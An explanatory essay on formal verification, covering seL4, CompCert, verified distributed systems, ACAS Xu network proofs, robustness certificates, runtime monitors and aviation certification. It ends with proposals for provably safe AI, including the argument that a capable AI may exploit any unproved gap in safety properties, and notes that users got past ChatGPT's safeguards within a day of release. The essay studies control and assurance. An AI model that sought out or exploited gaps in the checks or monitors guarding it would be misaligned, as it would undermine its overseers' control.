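The model lets applications do anything, so the proof covers malicious requests as well as ordinary ones. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop.

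Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into research and reusable tools. Before the main work on the C proof began, student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects. The proof then exposed another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one, the interrupt hardware returned 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but a line of code checked for zero. Longer use would have exposed more of the 144, but probably not those that only an unusual request would trigger.

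A change to the kernel requires more proof work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that other parts of the proof relied on. The developers did at least find out what they had broken. Waymo, by contrast, learned from an incident on the road that its 2025 update made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

### What the proof takes for granted

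The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users of some types of processor no longer have to trust the compiler.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain. Some devices can write to memory directly, for instance, and the proof assumes that none of them overwrites the kernel. A faulty driver for such a device could therefore break a kernel whose own code is perfect. A separate proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, although an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers say openly that their hardware model doesn't capture every such leak.

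Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that users who download seL4 may also unknowingly get an unverified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations. Even a verified kernel doesn't make the system built on it verified.

### Random programs against a proved compiler

CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into processor instructions. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions behave as the source code specifies, provided the source code does nothing the C language leaves undefined.

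In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs that each had only one correct result, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

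CompCert's wrong-code bugs were all outside the proof. Six were in the unproved front end, which reads the source code. One made a program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. They did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the part of CompCert that optimises code, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code bugs in the development version.

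That clean record is no evidence about programs that use floating-point arithmetic, recursion or text strings, because Csmith didn't generate any. The proof of the optimisations does cover such programs, since it applies to every program that CompCert's model of C allows.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes faults that were found later. CompCert wrote some combined multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. The mistake lasted because few programs use these instructions. On four types of processor, CompCert could also silently produce wrong code for copying memory. Both faults were in unproved code that turns the compiler's internal instructions into text for the next tool.

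They also describe errors in the specification that apparently never caused any harm. For several processors, the specification omitted the fact that certain operations overwrite some registers, the processor's small internal storage slots. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in those registers. If a developer had added a common optimisation that used them to hold important values, CompCert would have generated wrong code "though all proofs would go through". The number conversion in Ariane 5's software was similarly safe only as long as the rocket flew like Ariane 4.

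Even when two programs have each been proved correct, the proofs may not combine. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, argued against compiling it with CompCert because the two proofs might rest on different assumptions about what C code means. He preferred to check the output of an ordinary compiler instead.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep them consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and deliberately disrupted the network and disks. They found 16 bugs:

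| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still meet its specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed, and accepted the program |
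| Protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. A sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The researchers caution against comparing the total number of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the result is impressive because protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

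IronFleet's server discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that the omission was a bug. They replied that they had known about it and that their definition of correctness didn't include discarding duplicates. Both sides agreed about what the proof covered, but an application programmer could easily have assumed that it covered more.

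One of the 11 bugs in the first row was a crash inside code generated from the proved part of Verdi. When one copy of the data fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the copy had missed. The proof covered lists of any length, but not the amount of memory a long one would need.

These cases suggest a pattern to test on other systems. A proof covers every input inside the model, including untried ones, and the remaining faults are in the specification, the assumptions and the interfaces with unproved parts. This is partly true by definition, since a sound proof rules out faults anywhere else. But it was not obvious beforehand that the proofs would hold up under years of attack, or that so many serious faults would remain outside them. A violation of a proved property while all the assumptions held would count against the pattern,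 and neither group of testers reported one. The sample is small, though, and Fonseca and colleagues note that they may have missed bugs in parts they examined less closely, such as the operating system.

### Can anyone prove that a program works?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against program verification long before these tests, in their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They said that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for a long, tedious proof about a program. They also objected that real programs change constantly and have very complicated specifications. They predicted that even if somebody built an automatic verifier, it would never accept a real program of 20,000 lines.

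The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. He argued that no proof can guarantee that a program will work, because a proof establishes facts about the program as a mathematical object, while a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical machine behaves.

Ten computer scientists answered Fetzer in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that he had misrepresented the goal of verification, which was never to provide an absolute guarantee. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) reads him as claiming that program verification is impossible, and refutes this with a specification that is true whatever happens. Every real program meets it, and the proof is one line long. This refutes the literal claim, but only with a specification that places no requirements on the machine.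 Proving something useful about a real computer requires assuming something about its hardware. Fetzer said he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on the letter, he credited the paper with some excellent observations. But he thought it had reduced the options to engineering that ignored verification and an unrealistic version of verification that only its most naive supporters defended.

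Fetzer's main point, that a proof about a model cannot by itself show that the model matches the physical world, still holds. Li and colleagues' formula includes that match as the assumption $A$, and seL4's developers write that assumptions about the physical world need other kinds of support. Verdi's crash is a good example, because its proof allowed a list to grow forever, which was impossible on the computer running it. This limits what a proof can guarantee, but it is no reason to do without one, since the same limit applies to an engineer's calculations for a bridge and nobody concludes that those are worthless.

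The 1979 argument has held up less well. seL4 is less than half the length of the imagined program, but it is a real kernel and its proof was completed. Nobody needs to read all 200,000 lines of that proof, because a small, simple program can check it. Checkers have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert, but they think it very unlikely that one would accidentally let through a wrong optimisation that tests also missed.

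De Millo and colleagues were right that changes take a lot of work and specifications are hard to write. The social process they described is still necessary for the specification, since only people can say whether it describes what they want. The proof makes this easier because people can review seL4's abstract specification instead of its C code, and the specification is a third as long and uses simpler concepts.

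### Testing what the proof assumes

A proof turns the question of whether a program works into several smaller questions about its assumptions. Suppose that a proof relies on assumptions $A_1,\dots,A_k$. Then

$$P(\text{the program meets its specification})\ge 1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(A_i\text{ is false}).$$

*What the Proofs Assume* lists six assumptions behind seL4's correctness proof. An engineer who has a 1% doubt about each can be at least 94% confident that the kernel will meet its specification. If her doubt about the devices that write directly to memory is 20% instead, this minimum falls to 75%. Evidence about the other five assumptions can't raise it above 80%, so she should test those devices next.

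Track records are often good evidence for assumptions of this kind. Millions of computers may use the same type of processor, so the assumption that it adds numbers correctly has a much longer record than any one kernel could build up. Rarely used features have less of a record, as with CompCert's multiply-and-add instructions. *What the Proofs Assume* also states that the hardware must stay within its operating conditions, so a record from an office computer may not apply to a satellite.

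The proof makes testing more efficient because testers can concentrate on the unproved parts. In the three distributed systems, the bugs were in interface components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these components that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests might catch a smaller share of unknown bugs. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) reports that developers of CompCert extensions also combine tests with proofs.

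Specifications can be tested too. One method is to deliberately break the program and see whether the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, as it did when Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's handling of duplicates, the specification doesn't require the missing behaviour. Another method is to try to prove that the specification is contradictory or false. *Vero* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can build verified software, reports 38 cases of faulty specifications in existing projects. In one case, two specifications for the same function contradicted each other, so no program could meet both. Others omitted a necessary condition on the inputs.

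One AI system found 33 of the 38 cases and another found 30, with 25 found by both. These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. The second system found 25 of the first one's 33, or about 76%. If it also found 76% of all the cases, there were

$$\frac{30}{25/33}\approx 40,$$

which leaves about two undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the two systems miss cases independently. If they tend to overlook the same kinds of mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, more faulty specifications remain.

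## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network

A trained neural network is a fixed program too, so a computer can prove properties of it even though nobody chose its numbers by hand. Researchers have tried this most on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together took up less than 3 megabytes.

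Engineers had tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A network also gives an answer for every point between the tested ones, and any of those answers could be wrong. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that an early prototype of the networks had certain properties at every point in a region.

### What the networks compute

ACAS Xu uses seven quantities: the distance $\rho$ and angle $\theta$ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading $\psi$, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers picked nine values for the time and trained a separate network for each combination of these values with the five possible previous advisories. Each of the 45 networks takes the other five quantities as inputs.

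Every network produces five scores, one for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested, property 3, requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In feet, radians and feet per second, it is

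$$\left.\begin{aligned}&1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10\\ &v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960\end{aligned}\right\}\;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{clear}}>\min_{a\neq\text{clear}}s_a,$$

where $s_a$ is the score for advisory $a$.

### Splitting a network into linear pieces

Each network has 300 internal units. A unit adds up weighted values from the layer before it to get a sum $s$ and passes on $\max(0,s)$, so it is "on" when the sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then quickly find an input that breaks the property or show that none exists.

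A network with two units shows how this works:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. There are four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | $0<x\le1$ | $x$ |
| Off | On | $-1\le x<0$ | $-x$ |
| Off | Off | $x=0$ | 0 |
| On | On | None | None |

The output stays at or below 1 in all of them, which proves the property.

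With $n$ undecided units there are $2^n$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network.

Reluplex avoids most of the splitting in practice. It lets a unit's sum and output disagree for a while and then repairs them. Suppose the question is whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 makes $y$ at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises $y$ to 0.5. That requires $h_1=0.5$, which requires $x=0.5$. The second unit's sum is then −0.5 and its output is 0, so everything fits, and Reluplex has found an answer without trying any cases. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. (Katz and colleagues use this network as their example and describe its output as always equal to its input. By their equations that holds only when $x$ isn't negative,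 but their question covers only such inputs.)

Bounds can also show whether a unit is on or off without splitting on it. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the second unit's sum can't be positive, so the unit must be off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks that the property applies to, in about eight hours total. Property 1, which concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, was much harder to prove. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

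### Today's verifiers

Newer tools rely more on good bounds. In the two-unit network, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, which shows only that $y\le2$. A straight line gives a better bound. When a unit's sum $s$ lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most $(s+1)/2$, and therefore

$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1.$$

That proves the property without splitting the problem into cases. The bound is still loose in places (at $x=0$ it allows any output up to 1, but the true output is 0). When a bound is too loose to prove a property, verifiers split the problem into cases.

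Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results of an annual contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with splitting. Its results on the main track include:

| Networks | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
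| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| An image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| All main-track networks | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

Three tools answered every ACAS Xu question within the 116-second limit, and the fastest took only a second or two on many of them. They ran on much better hardware than Reluplex did, but the improvement is still large.

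A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The questions about the largest network concern small changes to a picture, in some cases to a single pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they combine values in more complicated ways. α,β-CROWN couldn't settle more than a third of the questions about them.

The verifiers make mistakes as well. The competition recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. It recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The scoring can also miss errors, because a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. These may be a real advance, but false proofs would be hard to detect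 because the designers had removed most questions with findable counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other questions. The organisers want each verifier to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proofs for seL4.

### Counterexamples

A counterexample is often more useful to engineers than a proof, because they can run it and look at the result. Property 8 covers cases where an intruder is behind the aircraft, the vertical separation is large, and the previous advisory was "weak left". The network should either repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and its output differed from the original table. Signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

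Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues tested it on 36 networks, and it failed for 35. They report that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. That is plausible, and it would mean the specification was wrong rather than the networks. But an explanation given after a failure deserves some suspicion, because NASA came to accept eroded O-rings through similar explanations.

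Not all of the 47 counterexamples in the competition are faults either, because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks, and Katz and colleagues meant three of them for fewer. Four tools also refuted all 50 of a new set of monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu, which typically require an output to keep moving in one direction as an input increases. The organisers had not yet received a description of the set, so it is unclear whether any of these failures would matter in flight.

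### Certificates around a single input

"An intruder directly ahead" is easy to write as a range of numbers, but "a picture of a cat" is not, so for image classifiers researchers usually prove only that the answer stays the same when a particular input changes slightly. A network is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\delta$ if it gives the same answer for every $x'$ whose coordinates each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\delta$.

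Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five points. The network was robust at three of them for every radius tested, up to 0.1. At the other two, it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. The safe radius therefore varies from point to point, and each point needs its own check.

A stable answer can be wrong, and then the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the answer is both correct and provably stable. One of the hard-to-verify classifiers in the competition gets 83.5% of its test pictures right, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% when every colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

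Randomised smoothing takes a different route and works for networks of any size, because it never looks inside them. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common answer has probability $p$. Moving the input by a distance $r$ can lower that probability at worst to

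$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, so the answer can't change, as long as

$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing every value by about 0.01 moves the picture a distance roughly equal to the radius.

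Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. If a hundred times as many copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to 1.09. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean driving record. Both calculations assume that future samples come from the same mix as past ones, but here the assumption is true by construction because the computer draws the noise.

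### When the mix of inputs changes

Certificates around single inputs don't say how often a network will be right next year. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound on the average error after a distribution shift:

$$R_Q\le R_P+\rho L.$$

$R_P$ is the average error on the training distribution, and $R_Q$ is the average error on the new one. $\rho$ is an upper bound on the size of the shift, measured as the average distance one would have to move the old inputs to turn them into the new ones. $L$ bounds how fast the error can change when the input changes but the correct answer doesn't. A verifier can supply part of $L$ by bounding how fast the network's output changes with its input.

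With a training error of 2%, $\rho=0.1$ and $L=0.5$, the new error is at most 7%. If the verifier can only show that $L$ is below 20, the bound is 202%, which is too loose to be useful.

The bound also holds only if each input keeps the same correct answer. If regulators changed which way aircraft must turn in some encounter, the old advisory would become wrong for the same inputs.

Even with that assumption, the bound isn't true as stated. Take a collision-avoidance network that always advises "clear of conflict". Its output never changes, so $L=0$, and the bound implies that its error can't rise. But if dangerous encounters go from 1% of the total to 50%, its error goes from 1% to 50%. The published proof overlooks the fact that the correct answer differs from one input to another. An extra term repairs it:

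$$R_Q\le R_P+\rho\,(L+K),$$

where $K$ limits how fast the expected error of a fixed prediction can change as the input changes. $K$ describes the world, so no analysis of the network can supply it. It may be reasonable for something that varies gradually, such as the remaining life of an engine part. The correct advisory switches abruptly from "clear" to "turn", and then no finite $K$ will do.

The bound also applies to an average, so it can miss failures in a rare condition. If one encounter in 100,000 moves a distance of 100 units, $\rho$ grows by only 0.001, but the network could fail in every such encounter.

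One alternative is to describe the shift explicitly. In a set of competition questions about handwritten digits, a second network generates slanted versions of each digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly. Several tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover only slanted digits of the kind the second network can generate.

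### From the network to the aircraft

Property 3 is true of the prototype networks but implies very little about collisions. It covers cases where two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. An immediate strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The property is a sensible consistency check, but the aircraft's safety depends on what the network advised many seconds earlier.

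The property also allows any of the four turns, so a network could satisfy it while alternating between left and right. Ruling that out requires a proof about the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next inputs. Katz and colleagues left this for later work. They suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of the regions in which an ACAS X lookup table avoids collisions.

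Researchers have produced closed-loop proofs for simpler systems. In one set of competition problems, tools check controllers with two to six state variables to determine whether a proposed safety condition, once met, continues to hold from every state in a bounded range. The best tools proved 6 of the 12 cases and refuted the others. Another set concerns the stability of a small flying robot, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 cases. Those proofs use a neural network trained to approximate the physics of the robot's motion, so they depend on how good the approximation is.

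Sensors add another gap, because a proof covers the numbers that reach the network. If the distance reading can be wrong by 100 feet, a guarantee for true distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet requires a proof for readings of 1,400 to 1,900. That works when the error has a known limit, but the error from the failed sensor on the 737 MAX had no useful limit. Ordinary code must also select the right one of the 45 networks, and a proof about one network does not cover that code.

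A smaller problem is that proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Reluplex rounded its own calculations for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee a correct result. The competition used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it without either being wrong under the rules. Since 2026, only an exact counterexample can overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. An engineer can reduce the risk by proving each property with some margin and checking that rounding errors on the aircraft's own computer stay within that margin.

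### Handing over before the edge

When engineers can't prove enough about a network, they can limit the harm it can do. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor, a simple program that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. While the network controls the system, the monitor checks how close the system is to the point where a simpler backup could no longer keep it safe, and hands control to the backup before the system reaches that point.

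Suppose a network flies a drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second, and the drone must not cross a fence. The backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If switching takes half a second and the position reading may be 5 metres off, the monitor must act while the measured distance to the fence is still

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}+e=10+50+5=65\text{ metres}.$$

This guarantee depends on the speed limit, the brakes, the switch and the sensor. It requires no assumptions about the network, so the aircraft would never reach the fence even if the network steered toward it on every flight.

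In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for building critical systems in this way. Testing alone can't justify very high confidence, so engineers of conventional systems also rely on a nearly complete understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a learned system by experiment. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler guards, the last of which would be conventional and thoroughly assured. They contrast this with efforts to make the learned part trustworthy, and expect many systems to need some of both.

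The drone is an easy case because its fence is defined by coordinates. A self-driving car's guard has to locate other vehicles, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge usually takes machine learning as well. Waymo's closed lanes present the same difficulty, since a second learned system with similar cameras and training data might well miss the same cones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guards that work differently from the main system, several layers of protection, and very small operating domains.

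ACAS Xu is closer to the drone than to the car, because it has five numerical inputs and a monitor could easily check whether the current readings fall within a region covered by a proof. Almost every new camera image lies outside the neighbourhoods certified around earlier images. The car could compute a new certificate for each image as it arrives, but the certificate would show only that the network's answer is stable, and a stable answer about an unfamiliar object can be wrong.

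The obvious backup for ACAS Xu is the original table, but its size was the reason for using networks. Engineers could perhaps keep only the parts of the table that cover regions where a proof had failed.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators are starting with uses where an error would do little harm. DO-178, the standard for conventional airborne software, has assurance levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D and below, for minor effects. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, will at first accept no machine-learned components at levels A or B. EASA also requires developers to finish training before the system enters service.

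The existing certification rules fit neural networks badly. For conventional software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run. In a neural network, a single test can run all of the code, so full coverage is no evidence that the network will behave correctly on other inputs.

The FAA has worked through individual projects instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

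Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The two bodies were then aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

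EASA's own rules are at a similar stage. It published a proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA also took comments on a third version of its technical guidance until 12 August 2026, and EASA (2026) still called that version "proposed" in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

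The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar objection to DO-178. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for the network's expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and the completeness of its data, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. Verifiers can help with sensitivity, but judging whether the data cover the encounters an aircraft will meet requires knowledge of the airspace. EASA asks for numerical bounds on how well a network will perform beyond its training data, and those bounds also depend on how well the data cover such encounters. If regulators put a collision-avoidance network at level A or B, its developers would have no agreed standard to work to, however many of its properties they had proved.

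## Proposals for AI with proved safety: what would have to be specified

The ACAS Xu proofs constrain what a network advises, but they imply little about whether two aircraft will collide. Some researchers hope to go further for AI in general and prove facts about a system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the fullest plan. It argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in very capable systems, partly because somebody may be searching for inputs that testers missed. For example, testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its public release.

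### Three parts of a guarantee

The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or only an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

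Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of their levels:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
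| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has left unchecked | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

These proposals call for a verifier at level 8 or above. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model, because a level-10 proof that relies on a level-1 simulator only shows how the system behaves in that simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how doubt about the world model carries over into the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers $n$ steps, then

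$$P(\text{the specification holds in reality})\ge(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so meeting aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $3\times10^{-14}$. That number has to come from well-established physics or from a record of the model's predictions, because no proof about the controller can establish it. Littlewood and Strigini showed how little evidence a record of feasible length can provide for probabilities this low.

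People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of actions a person might take, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever action the person takes.

### The claim that only proof can give control

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI more capable than people. They would have powerful hardware run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. AI could write both the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. The checker can be tiny (one for the Metamath proof language takes about 300 lines of Python), so people could trust it without trusting the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of this code to be conventional software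 that reproduces what neural networks have learned, because the networks themselves are too messy to verify easily.

Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. Computers have a finite number of states. So if a safety property has no proof, the argument goes, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

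This works for a machine that the axioms describe completely. But engineers usually know only that they haven't found a proof, not that none exists, because even the shortest proof may be far too long to find.

The theorem also can't show that the axioms are true of a physical machine. Dalrymple and colleagues cite attacks that exploit the physical properties of the hardware running formally verified systems. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs about hardware, sensors and tamper detection, but each of these adds another physical model that could be wrong. Their case is strongest for requirements that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials.

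### A self-driving car that doesn't cause crashes

An online post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, works through a less ambitious example. It aims only for a car that doesn't cause crashes, since no car can stop a reckless driver from hitting it. The argument has several layers:

| Layer | What engineers would show | What they would take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | Some software faults, such as deadlocks, can't happen | The hardware behaves as modelled |
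| Sensors | A low failure rate, by ordinary reliability engineering | The rate holds in the conditions the car meets |
| Driving rules | A car that obeys them doesn't cause crashes | Sensor data are correct, and other people behave within stated limits |
| Gate around the neural network | The car never takes an action the rules forbid | The gate has a correct picture of the road |

The driving rules come from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One rule requires a car to be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian, even if it accelerates throughout its response time before braking. For a car with speed $v$, response time $t$, acceleration $a$ and braking $b$, and a pedestrian standing still ahead of it, the necessary distance is

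$$vt+\tfrac12at^2+\frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}+0.5\text{ metres}.$$

At 36 km/h, with a half-second response, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², the required distance is about 18 metres. If ice halves the braking, the distance is 30 metres. A car that keeps 18 metres away because it doesn't account for the ice will hit the pedestrian, although the theorem is still correct.

Moving pedestrians are harder. Suppose the model allows anyone on the pavement to run into the road at 3 metres per second. Somebody standing two metres from the car's path could reach it in two-thirds of a second. To be sure of stopping first, the car could go no faster than about 3 km/h, even without the extra acceleration. To let the car drive at a useful speed, its designers have to use a model that assumes people on pavements mostly stay there, which is sometimes false.

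In the discussion under the post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich argued that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A self-driving car must detect when its perception is unreliable, and he thinks nobody can guarantee this for objects unlike any it was trained on. He added that the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport are hard to predict, and that safety needs continual maintenance after release, which budget cuts and staff turnover can undermine. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The post's author changed the title and agreed that safety cannot be proved for open worlds in general, but did not think this defeats the narrower goal.

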